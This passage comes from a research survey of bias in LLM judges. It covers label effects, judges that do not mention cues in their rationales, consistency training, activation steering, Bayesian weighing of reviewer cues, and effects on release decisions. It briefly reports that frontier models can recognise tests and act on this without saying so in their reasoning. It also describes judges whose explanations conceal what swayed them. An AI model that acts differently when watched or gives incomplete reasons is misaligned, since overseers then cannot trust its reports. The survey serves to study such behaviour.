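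Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B often mentioned the dates on factual answers, yet their choices shifted about as much as those of Llama3-70B, which never mentioned them. Mentioning a cue evidently didn't stop it from influencing their choices. Both also mentioned ethnicity fairly often, but their choices showed almost no net shift. Gender labels had small, inconsistent effects, and no judge mentioned them.

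Both papers define their shift measure as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but their tables report the difference between two selection rates, which is a net figure like the gap. GPT-4o's rates of 72% and 42% give a shift of 30 points, but the share of verdicts that flipped could be anywhere from 30% to 86%. Some verdicts may also have flipped for ethnicity, even though its shift is zero.

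The acknowledgment rates cover all rationales, including those for verdicts that stayed the same. A rate of zero therefore rules out mentions among the changed verdicts, but a high rate doesn't necessarily show that there were any. For Qwen3-235B and the date labels, 57% of the 200 rationales mentioned the date, which leaves 86 that didn't. The verdict changed in at least 32 pairs, which account for 64 rationales. All 64 could be among the 86, so the judge could have mentioned the date only when its verdict stayed the same. A table counting pairs by whether the verdict changed and whether the rationales mentioned the date would show if this happened.

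#### Reasons written after the choice

In both studies, the judge had to output its choice first and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better". The prompt also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which invites reasons about the text. A judge following that prompt might leave out the label even if longer reasoning before the choice would have mentioned it. The results show that short justifications can hide a label's effect, but they don't establish that judges which reason first would be equally silent. (The program that found no mention of stated consequences was searching for reasoning of that kind, but it may have had no text to search.)

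The order can also affect the verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared verdicts that judges gave after writing an explanation with verdicts the same judges gave without one. On hard comparisons, weaker judges were much less consistent without the explanation, while a few strong ones were about as consistent or slightly more so.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* goes further and makes the judge write notes with quoted evidence before it scores anything. The judge can't change these notes afterwards. The experimenters showed judges swapped labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave their verdict first changed it 76% to 85% of the time after the correction, compared with 5% to 22% for judges that wrote notes first. Much of this difference may come from ties. The pairs were paraphrases of nearly equal quality, and without labels the judges that wrote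 notes first called 82% to 94% of them ties, while the judges that gave their verdict first almost never did.

### Counting mentions

Neither of the two studies of silent judges explains how it identified mentions of the cue. *The Silent Judge* counts a mention only if the rationale gives the cue as a reason for the verdict, while *The Judge Who Never Admits* counts any explicit reference to the cue.

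That distinction can change the results substantially. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified the 10,276 responses from *Lie to Me* in which a hint had changed the answer. One method searched for keywords and sent responses without a match to a panel of three models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The first method found acknowledgment in 82.6% of the responses and the second in 69.7%.

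| Hint | Keywords, then a panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Expected answer of an automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword search and Sonnet give different results for the professor's opinion because of responses like one where the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as acknowledgment, but Sonnet doesn't, because the analysis reads as independent. Both readings are defensible. The mention is enough to warn someone that the hint was there, but not to explain why the model answered B, especially since it had given a different answer without the hint.

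Keywords also miss indirect references. One response chose D because it fitted "the expected format", which Sonnet took as a reference to the metadata. That may be right, but a second model can also read too much into an ordinary phrase. Which model looks most open also depends on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 under the keyword method and seventh under Sonnet. Young had no human labels to check either method against.

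Arcuschin and colleagues tested how well models could detect whether a piece of reasoning cited a given factor. Two of the researchers judged 100 samples themselves, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.74. The best models matched the human consensus 90% of the time, and the cheaper model used in the main experiment matched it 84% of the time. The cheaper model mostly erred by counting a factor as cited when the people did not. Dismissals were particularly hard to classify. Arcuschin and colleagues define "not a factor" as a citation, but they treat some similar remarks as detection errors when discussing limitations. Coding bare mentions, reasons and rejections separately would avoid this problem.

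Human readers are slow, disagree about what counts as a reason, and can be swayed by a label already on the screen. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) checked automatic labels of AI agents' behaviour, but its reviewer could see those labels and often confirmed a whole set in one step. The detector and the reviewer agreed on 67 of 81 cases (83%) for one rare behaviour, whether an agent verified its work. A detector that always answered "no" would have agreed on 75, and kappa was only 0.29. Raw agreement can mislead in the same way when researchers validate a coder on rationales that hardly ever mention the cue.

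### Training a model to reason alike under both prompts

If a model's reasons differ between the two prompts, one remedy is to train it to give the same reasons for both. In Chua and colleagues' method, bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a question under the unbiased prompt. The researchers then add a suggestion to the prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer, and train the model to produce its original reasoning in response. They pick the suggested answer at random so that it carries no information, and they don't need to know the correct answer.

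They trained GPT-3.5 on 10,000 such examples and compared it with a control version trained on its own responses to unbiased prompts. The figures below are percentages. For most biases, they show how much more often a model gave the favoured wrong answer with the cue than without it.

| Bias | Before training | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
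| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers, in pairwise judging | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The bias used in training fell by 86% on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. The other eight biases fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. Coherent but biased reasoning on the exam questions fell from 27.2% of responses to 15.1%.

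The method failed in the only test that involved judging. GPT-3.5 compared two answers and changed its choice in about half of cases when their order was swapped, both before and after training. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. A label naming an answer's author is biasing text, so the method may work better on labels, but the experiment didn't test that.

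The training makes a model less responsive to cues but no more likely to mention them. After training, the model mentioned the user's suggestion in none of the biased responses that the researchers checked, compared with 4% before. The training also teaches the model to repeat what it does under the unbiased prompt, including its mistakes. It may also hurt performance when the user's wishes matter, since accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required repeating a user's mistake.

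### Looking inside the judge

When a rationale doesn't mention the cue, another option is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, recorded the activations just before a judge gave its score, for the same answer with and without a cue. For each kind of cue, they used the cases where the score had clearly changed to estimate a direction in which the activations moved.

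Xu and colleagues then changed the activations directly. Adding the direction for a negative cue to an answer without one lowered its score, and subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score back near its original level. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, though they do not claim that the judge normally relies on it alone.

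The activations also helped predict which answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, a simple predictor scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. Detecting a cue was much easier than detecting its influence, as a similar predictor scored about 0.97 at telling whether a negative cue was present, even when the judge's score hadn't changed. A trace of the cue in the activations is therefore a bit like a mention in the rationale, because both show that the judge registered the cue but not whether it affected the score.

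The judges in the main experiments gave a score without any reasoning, so the study doesn't compare activations with rationales case by case. Its cues were also part of the submitted answer or attached to it. Four of the seven kinds of cue kept the original wording and added a line, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. For the other three, a language model edited the answer to change its length or tone or to insert citations. People checked that the changes to length and tone preserved quality, but the invented citations, like those in CALM, can make an answer worse. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which outside users of most commercial judges don't have.

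## When the difference does not measure bias or reliability

A gap measures how much a cue changes a judge's verdicts. It is bias only if the cue should not have affected the verdicts, and a small gap is evidence of reliability only if nothing else kept the gap small. Either condition can fail, and even when both hold, the judge may behave differently in real use.

### When the cue is evidence

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that an answer is right. The prompt then adds that a reviewer who is correct 80% of the time called the answer wrong. Such a reviewer rejects 20% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so by Bayes' rule

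$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

The judge should now think the answer is probably wrong, and if it has to write PASS or FAIL, its verdict should flip. (This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with whatever made the judge unsure.)

The experimenter knows that the cue carries no information because the reviewer doesn't exist, but the judge has only the prompt to go on. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own results. They gave judges random earlier scores without disclosing that the scores were random, so they claim only that judges fail to stay independent of scores that look genuine.

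Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that ignoring the source of a claim is a policy that needs defending. Who made a claim matters little when a judge can check it directly, but when it can't, the speaker's identity is evidence, especially if the claim goes against the speaker's interests, as when an environmental group acknowledges the benefits of nuclear power. But Loi also wants judges to keep the credibility of a source separate from the strength of an argument. In one of his exploratory runs, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for Germany's constitutional limit on debt at 0.65 with no source and 0.60 when the prompt attributed it to a leader of the Social Democrats, because the argument seemed inconsistent with her party's position. That inconsistency is a reason to doubt the attribution, but it has no bearing on the quality of the argument.

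The same ambiguity affects the finding that labels matter most when a judge is unsure. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B estimated quantities after being given a suggested number. The number typically had no effect on estimates of facts the model had learned, but estimates of invented quantities almost equalled it. The paper acknowledges that using the number may have been rational, since no other information was available, so the result is not clear evidence of extreme suggestibility. Similarly, a judge that follows a label only on close calls could be biased, or it could be using the label as Bayes' rule recommends.

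However, evaluators often want an independent measurement rather than the judge's best guess. Suppose a team already has the reviewer's verdict and asks the judge for a second opinion. The judge reads the review and correctly reports 37%. The team then combines that figure with the reviewer's verdict, as it would with any independent opinion, and gets 13%, which counts the review twice. The judge reasoned well, but its score includes information the team wanted to keep out. Removing the review from the prompt fixes this.

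A judge that fell from 70% to 10% because of the same review would be giving the reviewer far too much weight, which is a fault whether or not the team wants the review considered. On a pass-or-fail scale, both judges flip from pass to fail, so the flip alone can't distinguish them.

### Varying what the judge knows about the source

One way to distinguish them is to state how accurate the source is and vary the number. For a judge that starts at 70%, Bayes' rule gives these results:

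| Reviewer's stated accuracy | Confidence after "wrong" | Confidence after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 61% | 78% |
| 80% | 37% | 90% |
| 95% | 11% | 98% |

A judge that uses the cue as evidence should shift its judgment only a little for the reviewer with 60% accuracy and a lot for the one with 95%. If it shifts equally for all four reviewers, it isn't weighing evidence. The prompt should also state where the accuracy figure comes from. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), a study of how models weigh evidence, tells the model that a source was accurate 95% or 55% of the time on earlier, independently checked tasks. The same wording would work for a reviewer of answers.

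Experiments of this kind suggest that models answering questions often weigh sources badly. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. The other model was fictitious, like the reviewer above. When its answer contradicted Gemma's and the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Advice that agreed with Gemma changed its confidence by almost exactly the right amount.

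With two options, contrary advice should change a model's answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. An adviser with 50% accuracy should therefore change nothing, and Gemma was told that 50% was chance. It nevertheless switched most of the answers in which it had less than about 77% confidence. This threshold rose to 92% for advisers with 60% accuracy and 96% for those with 70%.

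In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two small models, each with about 2 billion parameters, that a predictor with a stated accuracy had picked a particular option in a four-choice question. The stated accuracies included values below chance, which is 25%. The table shows how often the models chose the predictor's option.

| Predictor's stated accuracy | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B | What Bayes' rule recommends |
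|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 49% | 49% | |
| 0% | 79% | 73% | Never choose it |
| 25% (chance) | 85% | 72% | No change |
| 95% | 94% | 75% | A large increase |

A predictor that is always wrong rules out the option it picks, but both models chose that option much more often after seeing the prediction. They did respond a little to the stated accuracy. Between 5% and 95%, Qwen's log-odds shifted a quarter as much as Bayes' rule requires, and Gemma's about a fifteenth as much. The models could follow a negative hint, since telling them that a professor thought the answer was *not* a given option pushed them away from it. Apparently they favored whichever option the prompt endorsed and mostly disregarded who endorsed it. As the title suggests, "My dog thinks the answer is" also swayed them, with an average effect equivalent to raising an option's probability from 50% to around 90%.

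Models can also give too little weight to their own view. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that, in arithmetic problems, nine models gave their initial view only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule would. At a weight of 0.4, the judge in the first example would end at 26% instead of 37%. In the paper's logic problems, models also adopted proposed answers 93% to 100% of the time after correctly rejecting the same answers in a separate check. This resembles the behavior of the tool-using judges that confirmed a piece of work was correct and then deferred to the supposed expert.

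None of these experiments involved judging, but Kapetanovic and colleagues have some evidence on whether a judge, GPT-4.1, treats an earlier score as information about quality. If it did, an earlier score of 1.0 should have lowered its own score more than 3.9 did. On a piece of creative writing, the probabilities behind its score were almost the same for both. On a summary, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, as it should if the earlier score was informative. When told to disregard earlier scores, the judge stopped distinguishing high ones from low ones but still marked the summary down on average.

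Another test is to tell the judge that the labels were assigned at random, using the same sentence in both prompts. If the gap remains, nobody can defend it as a sensible use of evidence. If the gap disappears, the judge had probably been treating the label as information, and the original gap shows that the label contaminated its score, but not that it reasoned badly. This test can mislead, because the judge may also take the sentence as a general warning, or may not believe it. Guo and colleagues tried something similar by attributing a hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The effect shrank to less than a quarter of the dog's, but on average both models still moved towards the suggested option.

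### When the verdict ought to change

Some added context should change a judge's verdict, and in those cases a flip rate near zero is a fault. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety. The judges classified requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. One dataset, NovelPrompts, has 194 English requests that contain slang or refer to events from after July 2024, close to when the judges' training data ends. Another has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which require local knowledge.

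Alloula and colleagues showed each judge a request alone, with a short explanation of its unfamiliar term, and with an explanation that belonged to a different request. One explanation says that "learn Chinese" is sports slang aimed at underperforming players. They measure a judge's sensitivity by the share of verdicts that change when they add an explanation and keep the definition of safety the same. This share is the flip rate, but here a higher value can be good.

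Relevant explanations raised the average F1 score on NovelPrompts by 0.06, or about 10%. Some judges gained more, such as GPT-OSS with 0.09, while Qwen3 got slightly worse. The explanations had no consistent benefit on the multilingual requests, where the judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. That figure is hard to interpret alone because an explanation doesn't change whether a request is safe, so a judge that was already right should keep its verdict. The F1 scores are needed to tell whether the changed verdicts were corrections or new mistakes.

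A second experiment gives stronger evidence of rigidity. It changed the definition of safety, and therefore the correct verdicts. One new definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Some of those changes may have been noise or changes to the wrong verdict, so the share of verdicts that changed correctly may be even lower.

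The judges could follow an unusual definition. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified over 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. When the prompt replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2 but kept the substance of the definitions, verdicts on the multilingual requests changed more than twice as often. This suggests that the judges learned a definition of "unsafe" in training that the prompt can't easily override. But relabelling doesn't reliably improve accuracy. It raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe items) from 57.5% to 68.1% under the first new definition. Under the second, when the judges assessed chatbot replies as well as requests, it lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

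Irrelevant explanations hardly changed the F1 scores. However, the judges that changed the most verdicts in response to them also tended to change the most in response to relevant explanations. Someone who tests judges only with irrelevant explanations and picks the one with the lowest flip rate may therefore get a judge that ignores useful context.

### How a gap of zero can hide faults

Even when the cues are irrelevant, a gap of zero has several possible causes besides a fair judge. In an invented example, a judge scores each of four answers out of 10 under both prompts, and the gap is zero every time.

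| Hidden fault | Unbiased scores | Biased scores | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge favours long answers (the first two), though all four are equally good | 9, 9, 6, 6 | 9, 9, 6, 6 | Vary the length of the answers |
| The cue would add a point, but there is no room | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Use weaker answers |
| The cue helps two answers and hurts two | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9, 9, 5, 5 | Compute the flip rate, or a gap for each kind of answer |
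| The judge gives everything a 7, though two answers are wrong | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Include answers known to be wrong |

Subtracting one prompt's scores from the other's removes any bias that both share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) has a likely example. LLM judges' ratings of how verbose a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters, presumably because people distinguish a long response from a long-winded one. Adding a label about the response's author to one prompt would not expose this. Checking whether several judges agree would not expose it either, because they may all have the same bias.

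A label can also have no effect because the judge can already get the same information from the answer. Suppose a judge recognises its own writing style and gives answers in that style an extra point. Adding a line that correctly names it as the author changes nothing, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the judge doesn't favour itself. Putting the label on other models' answers, as Anthropic did with its artificial logs, tests the effect of the label alone but would still miss favouritism triggered by style.

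A ceiling on scores can hide the effect of a cue that raises them and exaggerate the effect of one that lowers them, because scores at the top can only fall. To check for this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task where the average score without the cue was at least 3.0 and below 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The earlier score still lowered the judge's own score in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. The ceiling therefore can't explain the whole effect.

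Something similar may happen to accuracy. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers to make them more appealing and measured how often judges then preferred them. Qwen2.5-1.5B was wrong on 54.5% of the original coding pairs and 54.1% of the rewritten ones. Lai and colleagues point out that it was close to guessing from the start, and a judge that can't tell which program works has little accuracy to lose. But LLaMA-3.1-8B also started near chance on coding pairs, and its error rate rose from 52.4% to 61.5%, so appealing wrong answers can still push a guessing judge's accuracy well below chance. Qwen's result more likely means that the rewriting had little net effect on its choices, which isn't evidence that it can judge code well.

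Shifts in opposite directions can cancel when they are averaged. Loi describes a larger, preregistered study in which models rated the strength of political arguments. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security an average of 0.36 when the prompt attributed it to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it attributed it to College Republicans. An argument based on civil rights averaged 0.74 when attributed to CODEPINK and 0.72 when attributed to College Republicans. Across the two texts, the College Republicans attribution raised the rating by an average of 0.13, which is less than half its effect on the national security argument and in the opposite direction from its effect on the civil rights argument. A different mix of texts could easily have brought the average to zero.

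A judge that gives everything a 7 is like the stuck thermometer that Chen and colleagues describe, because its score does not depend on what it is judging. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) defines an ideal judgment as the one a judge would have given without the unwanted influence, and adds that this judgment need not be correct. Removing a bias may therefore still leave a worthless judgment. Finding out whether the judge is right requires checking it against known answers, as Guerra and colleagues did.

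### Whether the result holds in real use

The cues in most experiments are cruder than the context judges see in practice. Marioriyad and colleagues describe all their labels as synthetic, with no connection to who wrote an answer or when. Using synthetic labels makes their influence easy to measure, but removes any connection between label and quality that may exist outside the experiment. A judge that prefers medical advice dated 2025 to advice dated 1950 would often be right about real advice. The gap therefore measures how strongly the date influences the judge, but not how many errors that influence would cause in use.

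Tests with artificial cues could also underestimate the problem. A real review might point to a particular line and explain what is wrong with it, which may sway a judge more than one sentence from an anonymous expert.

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using 441 marketing messages that an older model had classified and people had then labelled. The older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when the prompt left out the older model's verdict, but only 25 when the prompt included it. The loss of 23 corrections is a realistic harm because the older model had actually made these errors.

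However, the net effect also depends on the older model's correct verdicts, which in practice would be in the prompts too. Without any earlier verdict, GPT-4.1 got 52 of the other 219 messages wrong, and seeing the correct verdicts would presumably have fixed some of these errors. If it had fixed more than 23, including the earlier verdicts would have improved accuracy overall. The experiment can't settle this, because the prompts for those 219 messages included only wrong labels. The same issue applies to the helpful flips that tool-using judges made after reading an earlier verdict.

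#### Judges that recognise a test

A judge might also behave differently because it recognises the experiment. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, developers and outside reviewers increasingly report that frontier models can tell when they are being tested, and Anthropic's Mythos has acted on this without any sign of it in its reasoning. A judge that noticed an odd line such as "This answer was written in 1950" might guess why the line was there and ignore it. The difference between the paired prompts would then be smaller than in ordinary use.

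This evidence is about models in general, not judges in a paired test, where recognition of the test is especially hard to measure. A judge's task is to evaluate something, so words like "test" and "evaluation" will appear in its reasoning anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that ordinary reasoning about assessing an answer can look like awareness of being tested. *Comparative analysis of black box methods* reports that reading the reasoning also missed the great majority of real evaluations, while models asked directly called nearly everything an evaluation, whether or not it was one.

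A judge could also recognize the experiment behind a prompt and still show the bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, some prompts named the psychological experiment they were based on. When the model estimated invented quantities, it followed the suggested number just as closely whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

Making the test harder to recognise may be more productive than trying to detect whether the judge recognised it. An experimenter could take prompts from a deployed system, including any notes and earlier scores they contain, and rerun them with one of those items removed or changed. If the gap in scores is much larger than it was with an artificial label, either the judge recognised the artificial test or the real context was more persuasive. Both are reasons not to rely on the artificial test.

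#### Changes of task and model

Results for one task or judge do not reliably predict results for another. In the experiments with earlier scores, the average drop over eight judges was 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for each of the other kinds of task. Among the judges, the drop ranged from 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It did not consistently rise or fall with model size, as the smallest of the three Llama models had the largest drop and the middle one had the smallest. The ranking of judges by accuracy can also change with the language. In the study by Alloula and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most accurate judge in Korean but ranked seventh in Japanese.

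Stronger judges tend to be more consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% of those from the much stronger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, accuracy and this flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. This is reassuring for anyone moving to a better judge, but the result comes from one dataset, and a 15% flip rate is still high.

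Whether context helps or harms can also depend on how accurate the judge already is. Kawada and Kellis found that the same evidence could improve weak models and make strong ones worse. In the extreme case, a judge always adopts the verdict of a reviewer who is right 80% of the time. A judge with 65% accuracy then gains 15 points, while one with 90% accuracy loses 10. A team that found the reviews useful with its old judge would need to repeat the test after upgrading.

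### When a shift changes a decision

Someone who uses a judge to rank models or approve releases needs to know whether a cue changes the outcome. Suppose three models have these average scores, and the developer releases any model that scores at least 7.0.

| Model | No cue | Uniform shift | Uneven shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| B | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| C | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The gap is −0.5 for both shifts. The uniform shift lowers every score by 0.5, which preserves the ranking but leaves model B below the threshold. The uneven shift lowers A by 0.9 and B by 0.1, so B overtakes A and is the only model released. A cue reverses the order of two models when the difference between their shifts is larger than the leader's advantage, which here is 0.3 points. When the top models on a leaderboard are almost tied, a very small difference in shifts is enough to reverse their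 order.

A judge that responds to a cue the same way for every answer can still shift scores unevenly if only some answers come with the cue. In the workflow that Kapetanovic and colleagues had in mind, only revised answers come with an earlier score. GPT-4.1 scored answers 0.41 points lower when the prompt included one. A revised answer would therefore have to be 0.41 points better than a competing first attempt to get the same score, even though the judge treats all revised answers alike.

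For release decisions, the important question is how many scores lie close to the threshold. Kapetanovic and colleagues counted an answer as accepted if it scored at least 4.0 out of 5. These four judges show how loosely the average shift and the acceptance rate are connected:

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
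| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |

Gemma's average score fell by about a quarter as much as DeepSeek-R1's, but its acceptance rate fell more. By contrast, GPT-4.1's average score on the piece of creative writing dropped from 5.00 to 4.36, one of the larger shifts in the study, but the text would have been accepted either way.

The surest way to find out whether the cue changes the decision is to run the actual candidates under both prompts, with the cue on whichever answers would carry it in practice, and compare the two rankings or lists of approved models. A second run with the unbiased prompt is also worthwhile, because two models with nearly equal scores may swap places through sampling noise alone.
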